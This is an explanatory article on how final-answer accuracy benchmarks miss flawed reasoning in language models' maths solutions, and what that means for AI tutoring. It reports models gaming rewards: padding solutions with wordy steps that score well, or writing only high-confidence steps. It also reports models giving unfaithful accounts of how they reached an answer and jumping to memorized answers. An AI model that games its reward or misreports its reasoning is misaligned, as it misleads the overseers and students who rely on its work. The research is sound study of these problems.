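# Whether accuracy-only benchmarks miss the reasoning and explanation quality that education needs

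## What an accuracy score records and what it leaves out

In AI research, a benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's responses. Most benchmarks of mathematical reasoning are scored by comparing the last line of each response with an answer key. The share of problems on which the two match is called final-answer accuracy. Developers quote it when they release a new language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and researchers use it to track progress from year to year.

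Companies including Duolingo and Khan Academy have started to use the same models for personalized lessons and real-time feedback, according to *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025). A tutor has to explain the steps of a solution to someone who does not yet understand them, and judge the steps a student writes. Final-answer accuracy measures neither skill. It might still predict both, but researchers disagree about how well.

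### From problem to score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a widely used school-level benchmark of about 8,500 word problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of mostly elementary arithmetic, and human writers composed both the problems and their solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the question is how many each person eats. The reference solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6, which is the entry in the key.

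To score a model, a researcher gives it the problem, and the model writes a response, usually a few lines of working followed by an answer. A short program then extracts the answer. In the set-up that *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes, the program takes the last number in the response and counts the problem as solved if that number exactly equals the key. A response whose last number is 6 scores one, and any other response scores zero. The accuracy is the average score over all the test problems.

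Now suppose a model responds that 4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies. (The problem is real, but this response is made up.) The program finds a 6 and awards the point. But the response never converts dozens into cookies or divides by 16, and it adds a number of batches to a number of dozens for no valid reason. Researchers use the term "false positive" for a solution that has the right final answer but at least one reasoning error.

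Benchmark builders have known about this from the start. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, who tested Google's mathematical model Minerva, counted a solution as correct "independent of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it". (Chain of thought is the field's name for the steps a model writes on the way to its answer.)

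Harder mathematics needs more careful matching because one answer can take many forms. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Each final answer is in a marked box, and the scoring rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignore the order of factors. Lewkowycz and colleagues used computer algebra to recognize that 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model that checks whether the submitted and correct answers mean the same thing, and a person steps in when the language model and the algebra program disagree. These methods make the comparison of answers more reliable, but they don't grade the working.

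### Why the method became standard

An accuracy score is cheap to produce. Balunovic and colleagues ran more than 50 models on problems from seven competitions for about $2,000 in fees. But their benchmark also includes olympiad problems that ask for a proof, and for these, experts had to write a marking scheme for each problem and two judges had to mark each solution.

Matching answers to a key also takes human judgment out of the scoring, so anyone with the key and the program can get the same score from the same responses. Longer answers are harder to grade consistently. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark built on open-ended detective cases, lists poor reproducibility among the problems with human grading, along with bias, effects of the order in which graders read the answers, and too little capacity for modern test sizes.

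A less obvious advantage of an answer key is that it doesn't prescribe a method. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores the final outcome as pass or fail. Its designers considered grading intermediate steps but decided against it, because specifying the steps risked giving away the intended solution path or biasing the system's analysis. They also use a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the work, but only as a diagnostic, since its scores shift with the wording of the grader's instructions. Grading steps could cause a similar problem with Beth's cookies. A student could share out each batch separately, giving everyone 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 cookies four times. That reasoning is sound, but a grader looking for "8 dozen" might mark it down.

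Accuracy scoring is not perfectly objective. *Skywork-Math* (2024) found that accuracy on MATH could vary by up to 5% depending on which program extracted the answers. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to compare answers and had to overrule it when it rejected √4 because the reference answer was 2. These faults can be fixed, but they are unrelated to false positives. *Emergent retokenization symmetry* calls exact matching "intentionally strict", but it is strict in only one direction, because it fails any solution that ends in the wrong number, however good the rest, and passes any that ends in the right one.

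### Splitting accuracy in two

Right answers come in two groups, those with a sound solution behind them and those without. A sound solution is one in which every written step is true and follows from what precedes it. The quantity an educator would want is the share of all problems on which the model produces one:

sound-solution rate = accuracy × share of right answers that are sound

The remainder, accuracy minus the sound-solution rate, is the rate of false positives. Here is an example with invented numbers:

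| | Accuracy | Share of right answers that are sound | Sound-solution rate | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 72% | 18% |
| Model B | 80% | 95% | 76% | 4% |

Model A has higher accuracy than Model B but produces fewer sound solutions, 72 to 76. For homework, it is arguably worse by more than that gap suggests. A student who checks answers against the back of the textbook will catch most of Model B's failures but none of Model A's 18 false positives, where the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. The matching answer also gives the student some reason to trust the flawed reasoning.

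Accuracy sets an upper limit on the rate of sound solutions, because a sound solution ends in the right answer, provided the answer key is correct. (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors.) This limit was informative when accuracy was low. Hendrycks and colleagues reported accuracies between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH in 2021, low enough to conclude without checking the working that those models could not teach competition mathematics. In MathArena's published results of September 18, 2026, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reproduces, two models scored 100% on that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad. At 100%, accuracy no longer limits the rate of sound solutions, and two such models can differ as sources of correct working only in how many of their correct answers have sound working behind them.

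Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced a metric that scores reasoning as well as final answers. A common measure, Pass@K, gives credit for a problem if at least one of K attempts ends in the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, gives credit only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. They used a small language model to judge the reasoning and manually checked its reliability. The gap that such audits find between correct answers and correct reasoning varies a good deal across models and problem sets.

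### Sound, faithful and useful

Discussions of "reasoning quality" often confuse soundness with two other properties, faithfulness and explanation quality. A written solution is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Explanation quality is how well a correct explanation helps a particular learner understand and later work alone.

In the cookie problem, a model's working can be sound, faithful or helpful to a student without being all three. Suppose a model has memorized the answer from its training data and writes only 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16 = 6. That line is sound, but it doesn't reflect how the model got the answer, and it does little for a nine-year-old who can't see where the 12 came from. A model that gets 6 by adding 4 and 2, and says so, faithfully reports a bad method. Another model might remember the 6 and lay out a clear plan (batches to dozens, dozens to cookies,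 cookies to people) but write 8 × 12 = 98 in the middle. That working is neither sound nor faithful, yet a student could use the plan to solve the next problem. Strictly, the term explanation quality covers only correct explanations, with good reason, since an error in the plan itself could leave the student with a misconception. The term therefore excludes this working, even though it would help the student.

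*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) documents a case of unfaithful working. Researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One internal path computed the rough size of the sum while a parallel path computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is correct, and it is better to teach a child than the one the model used. Faithfulness therefore has little value in itself for a tutor. Human teachers may also explain long division by a procedure they do not use in their own heads.

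Faithfulness matters indirectly because it affects how much we can infer about the working from a right answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the problem influences the answer only through the written steps. If the answer depends on the steps, most errors in them will make the answer wrong, so a right answer is decent evidence that the steps were right. But if the model bypasses the steps, the answer can be right whatever they contain.

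Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter. They cut off a model's working after each step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two nearly identical remarks about having perhaps made an error, but only one changed the chance of reaching that answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Responses to GSM8K problems were also less likely than responses to AIME problems to contain any step that changed the odds appreciably. This suggests that the answer seems to depend less on any particular line in school-level work. But the models were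 small, and the result does not show that they skip the working, because a high chance of success from the first line can also mean that a model will reliably do it.

Explanation quality has been measured less than either of the others. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's later expansion, includes some remarks on clarity, separate from correctness, from the human judges of its olympiad proofs. They consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. One open model, Qwen3.5-397B, often left out important details, and another, GLM 5, wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. The judges were experts, so a beginner might still struggle to follow a proof that satisfied them.

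### The vocabulary of tutoring

Education researchers have terms for the kinds of help a tutor gives. If a student is stuck on the problem about Beth's cookies, a hint is a prompt toward the next step, such as "How many cookies are in one batch?" A worked example is a complete step-by-step solution to a similar problem for the student to study. Scaffolding is temporary support that makes the task accessible, such as splitting it into three smaller questions, and the tutor withdraws it as the student improves.

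Software that does some of this is decades older than language models. A classic intelligent tutoring system contains a hand-built model of the steps that can solve a problem, compares each step a student enters with that model, and responds to errors immediately. If a student typed 4 + 2 = 6 on a problem where 6 is the right answer but addition is the wrong method, a program that checks only answers would mark it correct, while the tutoring system would flag the addition before the student continued. These systems take a lot of work to build. Designers can spend hundreds of hours on a single hour of instruction, and the approach has worked mainly in well-structured subjects such as algebra, geometry and programming. Language models can discuss nearly any problem without that preparation, but their feedback isn't guaranteed to be correct.

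Gupta and colleagues graded language models as tutors on qualities that an answer key does not cover. They scored each conversation from 1 to 4 on five criteria: clarity of explanation, feedback, scaffolded support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement. A 4 for scaffolding requires support that decreases as the student gains confidence. They judged the correctness of the tutor's statements separately.

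### Two positions

Some researchers think accuracy scores miss what teaching needs. Gupta and colleagues argue that skill at solving problems may not carry over to tutoring, and that benchmarks such as GSM8K leave out the intermediate steps and back-and-forth feedback that tutoring involves. Balunovic and colleagues, who run a final-answer benchmark themselves, call the emphasis on final answers potentially misleading because a model can reach them by recognizing a pattern or by brute-force enumeration. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) concludes that developers should verify the reasoning process itself. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists "accurately conveying ideas" among the mathematical abilities that its platform does not yet cover.

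The opposing view is that accuracy is an adequate proxy for reasoning quality, and is becoming a better one. Its proponents accept that a right answer doesn't prove the reasoning was correct, but argue that the two go together over many problems because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. Wen and colleagues formalize this argument for models trained with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. In the method they analyze, a model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. Their key assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

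Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the cookie problem. Five use sound working and reach 6. The other five are unsound, but one of them also reaches 6, by adding 4 and 2. The six attempts that reach 6 get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, so the average is 0.6. Each right answer is 0.4 above the average and each wrong one is 0.6 below it. The sound attempts therefore average +0.4, and the unsound ones average (0.4 − 4 × 0.6) ÷ 5 = −0.4. Training pushes the model toward sound working even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

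The argument is a good one as far as it goes, but it concerns averages. The attempt that added 4 and 2 gets the same +0.4 as the five sound ones, so training strengthens it too. On problems where a guess or a remembered answer often hits the key, the advantage of sound working narrows. And once all ten attempts end in 6, every reward equals the average and the signal vanishes, whatever mixture of good and bad working remains. (The theorem assumes that rewards within the group vary.)

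Some direct evidence also supports using accuracy as a proxy for reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that final-answer benchmarks test question answering and do not directly test reasoning. Yet it reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models.

Accuracy can stand in for teaching ability only if highly accurate models also produce sound working, and if sound working goes with explanations and feedback that students can learn from. The training argument and the shrinking gap support only the first link. A model might solve Beth's problem soundly every time and still fail to help a student who has just added 4 and 2. Audits of written solutions can test the first link, but testing the second requires evidence from tutoring and from students.

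## How a wrong derivation reaches the right answer

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* studies false positives, which are right answers reached through flawed working. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an outcome reward and had it attempt 170 competition problems four times each. The problems came from MATH, two US contests (the AIME and the easier AMC) and OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways the false positives had arisen. Four graduate students then checked the responses by hand, sorted the false positives and revised the list.

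### Six kinds of false positive

They ended up with six kinds and 131 instances. A single solution can contain more than one kind.

| Kind | Count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked precondition | 34 | Divides an equation by x without checking that x is not 0; the true solution is x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | "Cancels" the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Overgeneralizing from a few cases | 21 | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is |
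| Unexplained jump | 21 | After some confused steps, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the triangle of largest area happens to be |
| Error with no effect on the result | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

These errors would not all matter equally in a classroom. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2 and loses the other solution, x = 0. If the question asks for the positive solution, the answer is still correct, and many teachers would take off a mark at most. Errors with no effect on the result are often just as minor. These two kinds of error account for 49 of the 131 instances, so a count of false positives includes a fair number of solutions whose main argument is intact.

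The other kinds leave a gap in the argument itself. n² + n is always even because it equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but three checks don't prove that. Relying on a few checks would also convince a student that n² + n + 41 is always prime. It is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41. A solution that assumes the triangle is equilateral doesn't show why no other triangle has a larger area, which is what a student most needs to see.

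The study calls unexplained jumps "Miracle Steps". In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes the correct answer, x = 73. In another, the task is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 with no derivation. It tests this pair only at n = 1 and declares it the unique solution.

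How often this happens depends on the problems. The annotators also labelled right answers from this model and from a second version trained on rubrics, as described below. Across both versions combined, they found flaws in 14% of the right answers on MATH, 41% on the AIME, 45% on the AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. Ordinary homework is easier than any of these sets, so its rate may be lower still.

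On multiple-choice questions, a wrong analysis can easily lead to the right option. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a physics question that a model answered correctly even though it mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south pole. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked 20 correct answers by hand from each of three benchmarks. They found flawed reasoning in 10 of the 20 from a multiple-choice science test, compared with 4 and 1 from two years of the AIME, a math competition with integer answers.

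### Cancelling the sixes

Numerical coincidences are a particular worry for teaching, because the bad method looks like a rule that a student could reuse. Here is the fraction from the table:

16/64 → strike out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath → 1/4

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the method is wrong. A sound derivation divides top and bottom by a common factor: 16/64 = (16 × 1)/(16 × 4) = 1/4. The 6 is a digit, worth 6 in 16 and 60 in 64, and is not a factor of either number, so it can't be cancelled. The same method fails on 12/24, where striking out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

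It's possible to work out exactly how often the trick succeeds. Let the numerator have digits a and b, and the denominator digits b and c. Striking out b gives the right value only if

(10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, which means c(10a + b) = a(10b + c).

With digits from 1 to 9, and leaving out trivial cases such as 33/33, there are 720 such fractions. The equation holds for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The trick would pass a test whose only fraction was one of these four, but a test of a dozen fractions picked at random would almost certainly expose it. Accuracy scores can be defended on the same grounds, since bad methods fail over many problems, but this defence does not help the student who asked about 16/64.

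Competition formats also produce coincidentally correct answers. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so a problem whose natural answer is a fraction m/n often asks for m + n. In the study's example, a wrong probability of 9/20 gives the same final answer as the correct 7/22, because the numerator and denominator add up to 29 in both.

A subtler case comes from the small model's output. A point goes through the same transformation (reflect in the x-axis, move up 2, reflect in the y-axis) six times and ends at (−7, −1). The question asks where it started. The model counted each of the three steps as a whole transformation, so it undid only two transformations instead of six. Its answer was still right because applying this transformation twice returns every point to where it started, so undoing it twice gives the same point as undoing it six times.

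### Answers without any working

If the working did not produce the answer 73, the model must have reached it some other way. To find out how, the team made the model give only a final answer, with no steps, and collected its 64 most probable guesses. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with unexplained jumps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time.

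The team thinks memorization is a significant part of the explanation. On this account, the model's training data included many of these problems with their answers, and when a derivation fails, the model outputs the memorized answer. The team considered three other explanations and found each insufficient.

One explanation is that the problems are simple enough to solve without written steps. The team replies that the model solves fewer than 20% of competition-level problems on its first try, even when it writes out its steps. That is a good reply for AIME and OlympiadBench but a weaker one for MATH, where the small models were usually right.

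Guessing from a few possible answers cannot explain how wrong derivations reach the right answer on AIME or OlympiadBench. AIME answers span too wide a range, and OlympiadBench has answers such as 2 to the power 1009.

The third is that the model uses cues in the problem to make an informed guess, and here the team's case looks weak. In one AIME problem, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and the task is to count the stack sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can win. The model's published guesses include 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518, which are within one of a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, respectively. The correct answer, 809, is within one of two fifths. A model that expects a repeating pattern and guesses how often it repeats could produce this list without having seen the answer. In a geometry problem where a circle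 has radius 13, all but one of the 13 published guesses are multiples of 13, including the correct answer, 468.

The team also argues that informed guessing should work much less well on OlympiadBench, where answers are more varied, and that the hit rate there was nevertheless comparable. But a formula can also be easy to guess. When a problem asks for an unknown function, most people try f(n) = n first.

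The gap between 83% and 63% doesn't show that memorization causes the unexplained jumps either, because guessable answers would also produce more of them. If the comparison rests on the 21 jumps in the table, 20 percentage points is about four cases. The team itself calls the link to memorization correlational.

Better evidence for memorization comes from outside the study. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier model from the same family, the first 60% of each problem's text. The model completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of a 500-problem sample of MATH and 20% of AIME 2024, but for none of AIME 2025, which came out after the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so for 3.8% of the MATH sample. Wu and colleagues report results for the Qwen3 series similar to those for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the small model had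 probably already seen at least some of the problems used in the direct-answer experiment.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same thing. When a model failed to finish its reasoning on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, it still gave the right answer 6.6% of the time. It never did so on AIME 2025, which was released after the model's training data ended. But it failed to finish on only 19 of those newer problems, and a 6.6% success rate would produce no right answers in 19 tries about a quarter of the time.

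Larger models may also compute the answer internally, without writing the steps down. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems with no written working, and 51% when it first received meaningless filler text. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends such tests to 43 benchmarks.

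If a model's unexplained jumps to the right answer come from memory, they should be rare on a worksheet a teacher has just written, where a failed derivation would end in a wrong answer. If they come from good guesses or computation the model doesn't write down, they will appear on new problems too.

### Stronger models on a set of hard cases

The team also tested four leading models, as of September 2025, on 32 problems. It chose problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed working. Each leading model gave one response per problem, and people graded every response.

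| Model | Right answers | Flawed among them | Sound solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) | 19 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 (42%) | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) | 13 |

The team picked problems likely to produce false positives, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models produce them in general. Newer models have also replaced all four. The comparison is still informative because it shows that accuracy ranks the four models correctly but makes them look much closer than they are. GPT-5 has 16% more right answers than o4-mini but nearly twice as many sound solutions.

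Some of the failures would matter to a student. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried a few others that failed, and stated that there was only one. That answer is correct, but testing a few pairs doesn't explain why there are no others. A sound solution uses the fact that x + y is at least 2√(xy) for positive x and y, with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is never less than 32ab, and equals it only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

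Other gradings were strict. All the models lost credit on a geometry problem for not considering that the collinear points D, E, C and F might lie in a different order. Most teachers would take the order from the problem. The annotators also noted that o4-mini wrote very short solutions, which may have inflated its count.

### Why rewarding answers keeps the shortcuts

An outcome reward gives the solution that jumps to 73 exactly as much credit as one that derives it. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put this in a formula. Let α be the probability that a model reasons soundly, and ε the probability that unsound reasoning hits the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then

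average reward = α + ε(1 − α).

Suppose α is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, so the average reward is 0.68. The model can raise it to 0.72 by reasoning soundly more often (α = 0.65), or by reaching the right answer more often when its reasoning is bad (ε = 0.3). The reward is the same in both cases, so it does not favour the first.

Wen and colleagues present a theorem that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning on average, but they accept that outcome training can also reinforce a bias from earlier training if that bias happens to give right answers. In an extreme case, Wu and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on the MATH sample, where it had probably memorized many answers, but did not reliably raise it on newly generated arithmetic problems.

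Researchers disagree about how many right answers still rest on flawed reasoning after outcome training. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and found that accuracy rose while the flawed share of right answers stayed at around 30%. Wen and colleagues trained a larger model from the same family and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, but a substantial fraction remained flawed even on easy problems that the model almost always got right. Ye and colleagues report the largest improvement, from 26% flawed before training to 8% after. They started from the same model as Ding and colleagues but used different training problems and a different model as judge, and their before and after figures may not come from the same set of problems. None of the three teams found that outcome training made reasoning worse on average.

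Changing the reward changes the result, which is the best evidence that the reward is part of the cause. Ding and colleagues gave right answers with flawed reasoning a lower reward than those with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the flawed share of a 32-billion-parameter model's right answers fell from 15.5% to 7.1% according to a model judge, and from 4 in 20 to 2 in 20 in a check by hand. Flawed solutions had some use early on, though. When a trial penalized them from the start, the model improved more slowly at first, although it ended up better.

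### Marking the working

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* addresses this problem by training on marks for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The instructions it receives include an example rubric for proving that four points form a square, which gives one point for stating a strategy, six for calculating the properties the strategy needs, and three for drawing the conclusion from them. The rubric has to accept any valid method, whether it uses sides, angles or diagonals.

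Gemini then marks sample solutions against these rubrics, and a small model, the Rubric Reward Model, is trained to reproduce the marks. In the final stage, the Rubric Reward Model's mark for each solution that the model in training writes replaces the right-or-wrong reward. A solution that jumps to the correct answer now gets a lower reward than one that derives it. The marks are imperfect, since 18% of the right answers with full marks were false positives, compared with 98% of those with a mark of 0.

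The team measured the effect with Pass@N, which counts an attempt as a success if its answer is right, and Verified Pass@N, which also requires sound working, like the CoT-Pass@K of Wen and colleagues. Each is the probability that at least one of N attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, three of them right and one of those three sound. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 10 contain no right answer, so Pass@2 is 18/28, or 64%. Twenty-one contain no sound solution, so Verified Pass@2 is 7/28, or 25%.

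On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model trained on outcomes and 62.6% for the one trained on rubrics. Much of that gain came from reaching the right answer on more problems, since ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%. The gap between the two metrics narrowed from 31 points to 21.

Gemini verified the solutions, and with 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if Gemini passes even one flawed solution. But in a comparison with human labels, Gemini passed 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained model and 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model, so these errors would tend to make the improvement from rubric training look smaller. Gemini more often made the opposite error, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound.

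Unexplained jumps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors with no effect on the result rose from 67 to 118, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions with more chances for mistakes. These counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave full marks, so they cover only flaws that a rubric could catch.

The change is smaller in the human labels. People found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers (38%) after outcome training and in 153 of 457 (33%) after rubric training. So rubric training added about 50 sound solutions and left the number of flawed ones almost unchanged. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of rubric training, because its right answers came from 139 problems instead of 121, and the extra problems were probably harder. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics and how much from Gemini,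 a far stronger model that wrote them and did the marking. Because of the cost, the team did not run the experiment that would separate the two.

### Filtering solutions with step scores

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, combines the two kinds of reward differently. It keeps the right-or-wrong reward and changes which solutions the model learns from. The model writes more solutions than it needs, and a process reward model, trained to judge individual steps, scores each one's steps. PROF ranks the solutions with right answers by their average step score and drops the lowest. It also balances the numbers of right and wrong answers as closely as it can.

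The filter is coarse. When it discarded the lower half of the right answers, it removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that random discarding would have removed. This lowers the flawed share of the remaining right answers from 26% to about 18%. After training, 6% of right answers were flawed, compared with 8% under outcome reward alone. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 51.7%. These gains are smaller than those reported for rubrics, but the two studies used different models, problems and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable. PROF's practical advantage is that nobody has to write a rubric for each problem.

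It also avoids a problem that arose when Ye and colleagues added the step scores directly to the reward. The model learned to pad its solutions with wordy, repetitive steps that scored well, and average accuracy fell to 47.3%, below that of outcome training. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which outcome rewards are reliable but carry little information, while step scores carry more but are easier to game. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a single rubric mark has a related weakness because it still reinforces wrong steps in a solution that does well overall.

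Ding and colleagues saw the opposite of padding when they tried a reward based on the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest. Its solutions scored well for a while, but the skipped steps were the difficult ones, which students usually need explained.

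## Grading a solution one step at a time

Someone has to read the working to find out how far a model's sound-solution rate falls below its accuracy. A step-level grader (a person or a model) judges each step of a solution. The grader then reports either the first-error step, meaning the earliest step that makes a false claim or an invalid inference, or the share of valid steps. These reports contain more information than a match with the answer key, but they are less reliable because even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong.

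### Splitting, judging and counting

The grader first needs a list of steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, got one by telling the models they tested to number their steps and perform one operation in each. Long working is harder to split because recent models include abandoned attempts and revisions in it. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, therefore grade a summary that keeps only the steps leading to the answer. But a summary can introduce faults. When experts checked 50 solutions that the team's grader had flagged, two were correct but had summaries with gaps in the logic.

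The grader also needs rules about what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a problem releases a body from height R. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use that value consistently. Step 7 then makes an unrelated mistake that determines the final answer, but the first-error step is still step 2. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error unless the solution makes a false claim along the way. Leaving out a justification counts as an error only if the claim itself is false.

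*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by using a program to generate puzzles from invented facts and rules. Because the program builds each puzzle, it also has a correct derivation. The table shows a five-step puzzle, with letters replacing the random words used as names.

| Step | Correct result | Model's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish a link between two characters | Link holds | Link holds |
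| p = (−71) × (−92) − 57 | 6,475 | 6,475 |
| q = 70 × 99 − 82 | 6,848 | 6,848 |
| r = (4p − 67) − (−80) | 25,913 | 26,047 |
| Answer = the smaller of 88r − 96 and −69 | −69 | −69 |

The model's value for r matches the result of adding 67 instead of subtracting it. The mistake doesn't affect the final answer, because the last step compares a number above two million with −69 and keeps the smaller one. The answer scores 1. The process scores 0.6, since three of the five steps are correct. The last step apparently fails too, because it uses the wrong value of r. A grader who reports the first incorrect step would say step 4.

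In another of their puzzles, a model makes the same slip in the sixth and last step, adding 48 where it should subtract 48. This time the mistake makes the final answer wrong, so the answer scores 0, while the process scores 5/6. A teacher would write the same comment on both solutions, but grading by the answer key gives the first full marks and the second none.

The process score allows for methods other than the program's. DeepSeek-R1 got full marks for solving one puzzle in two steps, where the program's derivation had five. But a solution can also lose marks for citing the wrong fact. On another puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 got every number right but lost half the marks because it cited fact 2 where the rule needed fact 3.

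This strictness matters when reading the overall results. Averaged over four sets of puzzles, GPT-5 mini scored 96% on answers and 91% on process, while GPT-4o scored 67% and 38%. On a much harder set, GPT-5 mini fell to 55% and 23%. Bad reasoning accounts for some of the gap between answer and process scores, but the format probably does too. Models had to list their steps in a prescribed notation, and a small model helped extract them. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 44% on answers and 2% on process. With a gap that wide, failure to follow the notation seems a likelier explanation than luck.

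ReasonEval, a grader that Xia, Li and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), measures whether a correct step is also useful, which neither the first-error step nor the share of valid steps can show. It estimates the probabilities that each step is correct and useful, correct but unhelpful, or wrong. Validity is the sum of the first two probabilities, and redundancy is the second. A step with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 therefore has a validity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.7. The whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps. A separate redundancy score is useful for teaching because a student can get lost in a solution that contains no errors. It would also detect the padding that Ye and colleagues saw when they rewarded step scores directly.

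### Labels that count right answers

Training a process reward model takes many labelled steps, and in the early work of 2022 and 2023 people supplied the labels. Human labels are still the standard, but they are expensive. Wu, Kong and colleagues collected expert labels for more than 40,000 solutions. To use the experts' time well, they ran their grader on each solution several times and sent the experts mainly the solutions whose verdicts differed.

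The cheaper method needs only an answer key. As in the experiment by Du and colleagues, a model finishes a solution several times from a given step. A program then counts how many of the continuations match the key. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the count into a label:

soft label = right continuations ÷ all continuations

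hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is right, otherwise 0

Suppose a model writes 8 × 12 = 98 while solving the problem about Beth's cookies. The program has a model finish the solution eight times. In three continuations, the model divides 98 by 16 and answers 6.125. In the other five, it also gets 6.125, but rechecks the multiplication because the number of cookies should be whole, and answers 6. (These counts are made up.) The soft label is 5/8, or 0.625, and the hard label is 1, both of which are too high for a false step.

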